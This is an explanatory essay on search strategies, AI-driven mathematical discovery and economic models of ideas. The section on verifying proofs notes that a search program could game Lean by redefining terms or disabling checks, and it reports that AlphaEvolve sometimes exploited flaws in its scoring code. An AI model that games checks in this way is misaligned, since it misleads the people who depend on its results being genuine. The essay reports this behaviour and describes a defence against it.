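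| One computer, 100 times faster | 9 hours |
| 100 ordinary computers, each with its own run | 62 minutes |
| One ordinary computer that restarts every hour | 10 hours |
| One computer, 100 times faster, that restarts after each hour's worth of work | 6 minutes |

The hundred computers are nearly 900 times faster than one, because one of them is almost certain to have a short run. But the single computer was losing much of its time to long runs. Cutting those runs off makes it 90 times faster without any extra hardware, and the faster computer is again ahead of the hundred ordinary ones.

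In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out when to restart a randomised search. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to give every run the same time limit, chosen to minimise the average total time. If nothing is known about the distribution, the searcher can use limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average time is then longer than the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best possible time. Restarts don't help a blind search, because its expected remaining time is the same however long it has already run.

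### Stopping at the first success

A searcher who tests one candidate at a time can stop as soon as one works. Testing this way, the company in the previous section with six candidate drugs and a rough predictor makes an average profit of $26.5 million. If it has to start all its tests together, only the first two are worth their cost of $10 million each. The third drug has a 15 per cent chance of working, but one of the first two may work anyway, so testing it would add only 9 percentage points to the chance of success, worth $9 million. Testing only two drugs lowers the chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent and the average profit to $20 million.

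But testing one at a time takes longer, so Agrawal and colleagues add a cost of delay to their model and compare the two approaches. In the table, money loses 10 per cent of its value for each year the company waits.

| Time per test | Average profit, one at a time | Average profit, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $6.3 million | $7.0 million |
| 6 years | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |
| 1 year | $22.4 million | $18.0 million |
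| No time | $26.5 million | $20.0 million |

Cutting the time per test from six years to one adds $11.8 million to the profit from testing in sequence, but only $7.4 million to the profit from testing in parallel. Faster tests help sequential testing more because the delays from several tests add up.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that research can settle into either of two patterns. Laboratories with slow tests do better to run them in parallel, which gives them less reason to pay for faster tests, while laboratories with fast tests do better to run them in sequence, which makes further speed worth more. A laboratory may therefore stay with slow, parallel tests even though fast, sequential ones would be more profitable, because switching means reorganising its work as well as buying equipment.

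The comparison leaves out batches of two or three tests, which might be better than either extreme. Testing in sequence would have another advantage that the profits above don't include, because each result gives information about the remaining candidates.

### The step that cannot be hurried

Even a single searcher can't always speed up the whole cycle of choosing, making and testing a candidate. Suppose a cycle takes ten days, of which nine are design and analysis and one is a test that can't be hurried. If faster computers do the nine days' work k times faster, the speed-up of the whole cycle is

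1/(0.1 + 0.9/k).

This is 5.3 when k is 10, 9.2 when k is 100, and 9.9 when k is 1,000. It can never exceed ten, because the test still takes a day. The rule is known as *Amdahl's law*, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computing in 1967.

After design and analysis become a thousand times faster, the test takes 99 per cent of the cycle. Halving the test time would then shorten the cycle by almost half, compared with only 5 per cent before the speed-up. More laboratories can run more cycles at once, but a search that needs 50 cycles in a row will still take at least 50 days.

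### Many short attempts or fewer long ones

With a fixed amount of compute, a language model can make many separate attempts at a problem or develop fewer attempts further. Researchers call the number of attempts in progress at once the *width* of the search and the amount of work on each attempt the *depth*.

*Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with a model searching for equations that fit scientific data. The model proposes equations, gets feedback on how well they fit, and revises the promising ones. The researchers allowed up to 128 proposals per problem and varied how many the model made in each round. Making all the proposals in one round left no chance to revise them, while making one at a time explored too narrowly. The best number per round was usually in between, and it tended to grow with the total allowed.

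Going from one proposal per round to 32 cut the running time on 24 biology problems from 7,622 to 1,586 seconds. Accuracy on the data used for fitting rose from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent, but this is less than half a problem on average, so it is safer to conclude only that the wider search was much faster and no less accurate. The search was 4.8 times faster rather than 32, probably because the proposals shared the same processors and each round had to wait for its slowest one. Dividing the search into separate groups did not reliably improve quality, though it might be expected to produce more varied ideas.

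In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system search for a better way to divide the compute. For each mathematics problem, they stored 128 attempts by a model and recorded the answer the model would have given after every 500 tokens. The programming tool Claude Code then wrote rules for when to start, continue, abandon or stop attempts, and tested them on the stored attempts without running the model again. The project, AutoTTS, took 160 minutes and cost about $40. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the resulting program starts new attempts when its confidence stops rising, and gives more compute to attempts that agree with the current majority.

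The table gives averages for four models on two competitions that Claude Code had not used when writing the rules.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 64 full attempts, then a majority vote | 45.2% | 1.08 million |
| One attempt at a time until enough answers agree | 45.2% | 0.51 million |
| AutoTTS, lower budget | 45.3% | 0.33 million |
| AutoTTS, higher budget | 47.1% | 0.62 million |

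AutoTTS matched the 64 attempts with about 69 per cent fewer tokens. But stopping when the answers agree, a simple rule that other researchers published in 2023, achieves about three quarters of that saving. Most of the extra accuracy with the higher budget came from one small model. On the two largest models, the simple rule was about as accurate as AutoTTS and used fewer tokens. However, the rule runs its attempts one after another, so a hard problem can take up to 64 times as long as a single attempt.

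These savings would be much smaller in a search for rare solutions. A majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts, so the searcher needs a verifier and can stop early only when the verifier accepts an answer. With a limit of 64 attempts and a 10 per cent chance of success on each, a model that stops at its first success makes about 10 attempts on average. If the chance is one in 1,000, it makes about 62.

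## AI searches for mathematical results and algorithms

A language model that searches by repeated attempts needs a reliable way to recognise a success. A computer can check many programs and mathematical proofs quickly, almost never accepting a wrong one. Since 2023 researchers have therefore used language models to look for new algorithms and theorems.

### Searching for programs

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, searched for solutions to problems such as the *cap set* problem. In this problem, each point has n coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and the task is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap around at the edges. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and the largest set previously found had 496.

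FunSearch did not search for sets directly. It searched for a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program then went down the ranking and added every point that didn't complete a line. The search repeated four steps:

1. It took a few of the best functions found so far and put them in a prompt.
2. A language model wrote a new function meant to improve on them.
3. An evaluator ran the new function and measured the set it produced.
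4. If the function worked, the system stored it with its score, and later prompts could draw on it.

Each run used about a million functions from the model. Four of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, so one success took 35 runs on average, or about 35 million functions. The size of the set served as a dense score, since a function that gave a set of 480 points was better than one that gave 400 and so was worth building on.

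DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, published in May 2025, used stronger models and changed whole programs rather than one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about three quarters and improved on it on about a fifth.

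DeepMind reports that FunSearch used millions of samples and AlphaEvolve used thousands. Each AlphaEvolve sample could be much longer, and testing it could take hours instead of minutes, so the saving in compute was smaller than the saving in samples. In separate tests, DeepMind removed AlphaEvolve's stored programs and limited it to a small language model. Results got worse each time, so both the loop and the model contributed.

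### Searching for proofs

Unlike a set of points, which can be nearly as large as the record, a proof with one false step does not establish its theorem. To search for proofs, researchers use *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic.

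In DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a language model writes part of a proof, Lean checks it, and any error messages go into the next prompt. A failed attempt therefore gives more information than a failed trial on a needle problem, because the messages show which step broke, though not whether the approach could ever work. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that in the full version, another model rates unfinished proofs for plausibility and novelty, and the agents share the best ones.

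Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the system on 353 statements from the open problems of the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. It settled nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 cost $300, the total comes to about $12,000 per settled statement. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that the nine statements come from seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

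Most of the extra machinery was unnecessary for these proofs. In a later test, a simple agent with only the language model and Lean's error messages also proved all nine statements, though at a higher cost on the hardest. But the researchers already knew that these nine could be proved, so the test doesn't show how many the simple agent would have settled if it had started with all 353.

Models can also be compared on a second set of problems, 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number patterns. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of them (9 per cent). In August 2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 (30 per cent). In that test, a minimal agent was as accurate as one with a library of papers and tools for planning and delegating work. Unless the budgets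 were very different, most of the improvement came from the model.

### Why mathematics suits this kind of search

As in drug screening, a test that accepts even 1 per cent of wrong candidates will pass mostly wrong ones if correct ones are rare enough. But if one proof attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker accepts only one wrong proof in a million, an accepted proof has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. With a good proof checker, a model can therefore fail thousands of times before it finds a proof, and the accepted proof can still be trusted.

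In the First Proof project, mathematicians gave language models ten problems from their own research. According to Scientific American, the models wrote confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. In the second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and thirty experts had to referee them, with two or three reading each one. The referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten problems.

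A search program could also exploit weaknesses in Lean. It might redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an assumption, or switch off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement matches a trusted copy exactly, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the kernel can recheck the whole proof from scratch.

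Tests that measure numbers are easier to fool than tests that check proofs. When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring code instead of finding a real solution. Such tests can also miss correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks because their verifiers would not have identified correct solutions reliably enough.

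The main disadvantage of formal proof is the work of writing it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument, but the money for running it may run out before it can submit a version that Lean accepts.

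### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest measurement of this kind of search, because its organisers fixed the problems and the budget in advance and reported every result. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and included only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

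Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and Astra resolved three more conjectures. One of them, from 1931, concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved this.

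| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Number 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. About 98 per cent of the money therefore went on attempts that produced no proof.

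### More compute or a better model

A pricing error in the benchmark run gave Astra a larger budget than intended, and it disproved conjecture 1 during the extra time. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to about $550. The official score excludes the disproof.

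| Compute used by Astra | Conjectures resolved | Average cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, counted up to $300 per attempt | 2 for about $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Same run, counted in full | 3 for about $37,000 | $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 for over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much resolved two and a half times as many conjectures. The later attempts were not systematic, so a better-planned search might have resolved more for the same money. But returns would also diminish like this if some conjectures were harder than others. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the earlier table. If all the conjectures had been equally hard for Astra, those successes would have been spread over about 13 conjectures instead of five.

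Extra attempts helped most with the three conjectures that Astra resolved only some of the time. Conjectures 74 and 126 didn't need them, and most of the others may need far too many. Three failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since a model with a 20 per cent chance per attempt would fail all three about half the time. But if the 56 unsolved conjectures were all equally hard, 172 failures would imply a chance of success of at most about 2 per cent per attempt.

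A better model can raise that chance itself. Two successes for Astra and none for GPT-5.6 Sol would be weak evidence of a difference on their own, but if all five models had been equally good, the chance that both successes came from Astra would be only 4 per cent. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 ten times out of ten, while the other four models failed on both.

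By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracker, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Twelve of these were not among Astra's five. Many of the 17 solutions came from a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month, most of them by a newer model. The newer model thus seems to have achieved more in two months than a further $200,000 of attempts with the old one did. But the comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI has not said how much it spent on each of these problems.

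### The price of a success and the price of a search

Most announcements of AI discoveries give much less information about cost than Epoch AI did. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results from an internal version of Astra on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $200 per result.

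That figure covers only the solutions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, and hadn't spent much on each (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

Nobody can work out what a discovery cost without knowing what share of attempts succeeded. At $200 per attempt, a result cost $2,000 if one attempt in ten succeeded and $20,000 if one in 100 did. By OpenAI's method, the two conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark run would have cost $465 instead of about $20,000.

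Tao made the same complaint about the field in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI used to show failed AI attempts on the website of its other benchmark of open problems, but stopped in June 2026.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave OpenAI's ten problems to Claude Fable and had solutions to five within a day, using a generic prompt and no internet access. He already knew that a language model could solve these problems, which OpenAI had not known when it began. If OpenAI tried 200 problems to find ten that it could solve, starting with those ten avoids 95 per cent of the search. The result therefore does not show that Astra was no great advance, as some critics concluded, although they were right that OpenAI had published no comparison with an older model. A fair comparison would give both models the whole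 original list, including the problems that OpenAI did not solve.

The second set of solutions provides some independent support for the results, especially since most of Claude's arguments differed from Astra's. OpenAI also released Lean proofs, which other people can check by computer, although Astra wrote them. Bloom counts Erdős problems 146 and 183, both on OpenAI's list, among the most important that AI has solved.

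### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's most expensive known search began a month later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the search found such a breakdown after 88 hours.

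OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems, and a few others, to groups of agents running on a new model more capable than Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. OpenAI also included easier problems, and nearly 100 agents found a solution to one of these, about fluids without viscosity, after about 50 hours.

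That success led OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the solution to the easier problem. OpenAI also encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

The agents used about 300 billion output tokens, including about 130 billion on the Navier–Stokes proof. Willison calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

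It is unclear how much of that compute the proof needed. The search combined a better model, the solution to an easier problem, shared ideas and a very large number of agents, and OpenAI reported no test that separated their effects. The model also changed during the search, when a further trained version became available. The rumour also helped, by making success seem likely enough to justify the expense. OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity but not Navier–Stokes itself.

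OpenAI published the proof together with a Lean version, which Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved. Anyone can rerun the Lean proof to check the formal statement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the official one. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as do two of the four official versions of the problem.

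### Four thousand problems

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It said it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, the first time in its series of announcements that it had disclosed such a total. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every one came from one agent answering one prompt, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof.

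Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3 per cent, but this isn't quite a success rate. OpenAI published only results that it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the families, however, contain only progress on a problem rather than a solution. A few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

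The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If all 4,000 problems took that long, the search used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure is higher if the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve, as Astra did in Epoch AI's test. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts and the compute used for each problem, but OpenAI published neither, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

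Independent checking has covered only part of the collection. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and Epoch AI accepts that the release solved many of the problems on its list. OpenAI concedes that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors. Engadget says the advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat claims about single-agent solutions as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them.

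### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out "greater than 2". A model can immediately disprove that statement, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. The proof checker Lean will correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture will still be open.

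This problem affects Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched on 26 November 2026. Visitors connect their own AI coding agents, which pick open problems and submit proofs in Lean. The site lists more than 60,000 problems, according to Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve*, and most of those solved so far come from the OEIS.

By 30 November the site reported 2,616 solved problems, about 4 per cent of its list. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* found that the site's activity page includes valid proofs of incorrectly stated questions. To account for this, the site has separate categories for proofs awaiting review, already known results and solutions to badly stated problems.

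A search through a long list of problems tends to solve the badly stated ones early, because they are often the easiest. Suppose 2 per cent of 60,000 statements contain a mistake that makes them trivial, and the agents solve all of these but only 2 per cent of the rest. They will then report about 2,400 solutions, half of them worthless. With more compute, the agents would solve more of the genuine problems and the worthless share would gradually fall, but somebody would still have to check which solutions were genuine.

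Reviewing statements is manageable for a short list. Fifty of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős came from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18. At ten minutes per statement, one person would need 10,000 hours to review all 60,000 on Left to Solve. Reviewing only the 2,616 reported solutions would take about 440 hours.

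## How rare good ideas set the pace of discovery

Chip designers and plant breeders try to beat the best design or variety so far, so each success raises the standard for the next. Their search has no fixed end point, unlike a mathematician's search for a proof, which can stop once the theorem is proved. The pace of progress in chip design and plant breeding depends on how often a new candidate beats the record, and by how much.

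### How often records fall

Suppose each candidate's quality is an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. After K draws, the next has on average a 1/(K + 1) chance of setting a record, since each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This is true of any distribution without ties. Counting the first draw as a record, a searcher can expect about 7 records in the first thousand draws, 14 in the first million and 21 in the first billion.

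The actual chance of a new record depends on how lucky the searcher has been. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that for large K, this chance is close to 1/K times a random factor that averages one. The expected wait for the next record is therefore longer in a field whose current record is unusually good.

A permanent increase in speed produces only a temporary burst of records. Suppose a field has made 10,000 draws a year for a century, a million in all. At that speed, it can expect about 0.01 records in the coming year. If new machines let it make 10 million draws a year, it can expect 2.4 records in the first year, 0.65 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth. Records keep coming at a steady rate only if the total number of draws grows by the same percentage every year.

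### How large the improvements are

The size of each improvement depends on the distribution's *tail*, which describes how quickly very good candidates become rare. In an exponential tail, each extra unit of quality divides the chance of finding a candidate at least that good by the same factor. In a normal distribution, this factor grows with each unit, so extreme values are rarer. In a *Pareto* tail with exponent α, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so doubling the quality always divides the chance by 2^α.

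The best of N draws is usually near the level that one draw in N exceeds. This level is ln N for an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and N^(1/α) for the Pareto distribution. The table gives the average best value, which for the normal distribution is in standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of draws | Normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
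| 1 million | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,770 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 21.3 | 56,000 |
| Effect of doubling a million draws | adds 0.14 | adds 0.69 | multiplies by 1.41 |

New records are equally frequent in all three columns, but the improvements differ greatly in size. After a million draws, the next record in the normal case is typically about 0.2 standard deviations better than the last. In the exponential case, it is better by 1 on average, the same average gain as for every earlier record. In the Pareto case, it is on average twice as good as the last.

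### Three models of economic growth

Economists use this mathematics to explain how research makes economies more productive. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) sets out to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over about four decades while the number of people employed in research grew sixfold.

In Kortum's model, researchers draw new production techniques from a probability distribution, and a patent is a draw that beats the best technique so far. If the total number of draws grows by 4 per cent a year, the number of patents per year stays constant. With a Pareto tail, each patent improves productivity by the same percentage on average, so productivity grows steadily, at 4 per cent divided by α. With an exponential tail, each patent would add a fixed amount on average, and the percentage growth rate would fall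 towards zero. To get steady growth, Kortum therefore has to assume both a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of draws.

Martin Weitzman's 1998 model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when Edison joined the electric lamp to the idea of a network that distributes gas. Each of N ideas can be in a combination or not, so there are 2^N combinations, or about a trillion for 40 ideas. Because combinations are so plentiful, Weitzman concluded that growth is limited by people's capacity to work through them rather than by their number. Steady growth therefore requires this capacity to keep growing.

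Jones combines the two models. In the combined model, researchers have a "cookbook" of every recipe they can make from N ingredients, and each recipe's quality is a random draw. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. If the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, the best of the 2^N recipes has a quality of about 0.69N, so when the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, the quality of the best recipe does too.

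| Tail | Number of draws grows by a steady percentage | Number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Growth rate falls towards zero | Steady growth, at half the rate of the ingredients |
| Exponential | Growth rate falls towards zero | Steady growth, at the rate of the ingredients |
| Pareto | Steady growth | Growth accelerates without limit |

Jones presents the model as a way to get steady growth without a Pareto tail, but the result still depends on the shape of the tail. If the logarithm of quality follows a normal distribution, growth accelerates without limit. Some other tails are so thin that even a combinatorial number of draws doesn't produce steady percentage growth.

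The model also implies an impossible number of trials. Doubling the quality of the best recipe takes twice as many ingredients, which squares the number of recipes. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 raises the number of recipes from about 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰. Jones replies that people can discard most bad combinations immediately, as chess grandmasters ignore most moves. But grandmasters can do this because similar positions call for similar moves, while in the model one recipe's quality reveals nothing about another's. Jones leaves recipes with related qualities to future work.

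Patent counts provide a way to compare the two models. Kortum's model predicts a constant number of record-beating ideas each year, while Jones's predicts exponential growth in that number, because improvements from a thin tail are small and adding the same percentage takes more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model would suggest, but 186,000 in 2019. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

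This evidence favours Jones's model, but not strongly. Legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patentable idea, and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

### Research productivity and Moore's law

If records become rarer as the number of draws grows, each improvement should take more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this using *research productivity*, which they define as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it.

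Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of components on a computer chip of a given size doubles about every two years. A doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), this means research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

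In Kortum's model, research productivity falls because the record keeps rising, even though every draw comes from a distribution as good as the first. The decline therefore doesn't show that the supply of good ideas is running out.

A fixed distribution describes progress in computer chips poorly, however. The number of researchers doubled every ten years, while the density of chips doubled every two. If each researcher made the same number of draws a year, density grew as the fifth power of the number of draws, which implies a Pareto tail with an α of only 0.2, too heavy for the distribution to have a finite average. More likely, each generation of chips gave designers a better starting point for the next.

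Critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, notes that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, but would take only 25 times as many researchers, according to the early version's estimate. Measured by added density, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

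Percentage growth is the right measure if every doubling of density brings the same benefit, but it badly understates progress if every additional component brings the same benefit. Either way, the industry needs many more researchers than before to keep doubling density on schedule.

The number of researchers may also overstate the amount of useful research, since larger groups duplicate more work. If useful research grows only as the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers produces about a ninefold increase in useful research. Productivity would then have fallen to about a ninth of its earlier level, instead of an eighteenth.

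The decline may not be limited to the United States. According to the blog Nintil, Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method elsewhere in a 2020 study and also found a decline.

### Better prediction or more draws

As in drug screening, better prediction can partly replace additional draws. If quality follows a normal distribution and a computer model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it, the top-scoring candidate out of a million is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in quality. Scoring a billion candidates increases this to 3.0, while keeping to a million but raising the correlation to 0.8 increases it to 3.9.

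*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) adds AI to a *knowledge production function*, a formula for how much new knowledge researchers produce from existing knowledge. If the world has A ideas, one researcher can use A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ at one half, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000. This falling share represents the "burden of knowledge", the growing difficulty of learning enough to contribute to a field.

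A researcher with access to A^φ ideas can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and makes

β(Z^θ − 1)/θ

discoveries per period. The parameter β multiplies the number of discoveries by the same factor whatever the size of the search space. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, represents how well researchers can find the useful combinations in a large space, and better prediction raises it. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes β ln Z, so discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher can use.

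The table gives the number of discoveries when β is 1.

| Ideas a researcher can use | Possible combinations | θ near 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 million | 14 | 30 | 75 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28 | 150 | 1,275 |

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries in every row, provided they don't duplicate one another's work. Raising θ from near 0 to 0.1 increases discoveries by less than half in the first row but more than fivefold in the last. In this model, better prediction increases discoveries more than additional draws do once the space is large enough.

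Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless find that a rise in θ speeds up growth only temporarily. They assume that θ falls back towards zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They consider this implausible, and their assumption rules it out, but they do not measure how θ changes. Their model therefore cannot be used to predict how long AI's contribution will last.

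Tools that help researchers find existing knowledge have a more lasting effect in the model because they raise φ. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and researchers don't duplicate work, the long-run growth rate is 1 per cent divided by (1 − φ). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the growth rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year.

Choosing combinations is only part of discovery. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide discovery into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing them. They multiply the productivities of the stages, so doubling any one doubles overall productivity, even if the other stages are slow.

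Other economists assume that the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation makes output only 4 per cent higher after 20 years, and 19 per cent higher after 40, than it would be if the economy grew at a constant rate. In a related calculation, which applies Amdahl's law to a whole economy, Jones found that automating all mental work, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50 per cent even if machines did it infinitely fast.

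### Searching where the data are

AI predicts best where data are plentiful, so it may draw researchers towards subjects that others have already explored. Economists call this the *streetlight effect*, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Even accurate data can do harm in this way. Suppose ten researchers can choose among ten projects. One project is worth 100 a year to each person who works on it, one is worth 60, and eight are worth 10. If the researchers know nothing and each try a different project, they average 24 in the first year. They then all move to the best project and average 924 each over ten years. Now suppose they learn from data in advance which project is worth 60. The others are worth 20 on average, so researchers who look only a year ahead all choose the known project, learn nothing about the rest,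 and earn 600 each over ten years.

Johannes Hoelzemann and colleagues used a theoretical model and an online experiment in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). They found that data about a good but not outstanding option can leave a group worse off than no data at all, because people explore less.

Evidence on how AI affects actual research is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. The narrowing is small, and the difference in output may partly reflect which scientists chose to use AI.

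They also cite a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known shapes. AI can therefore also direct researchers to neglected subjects when it supplies missing information about them.

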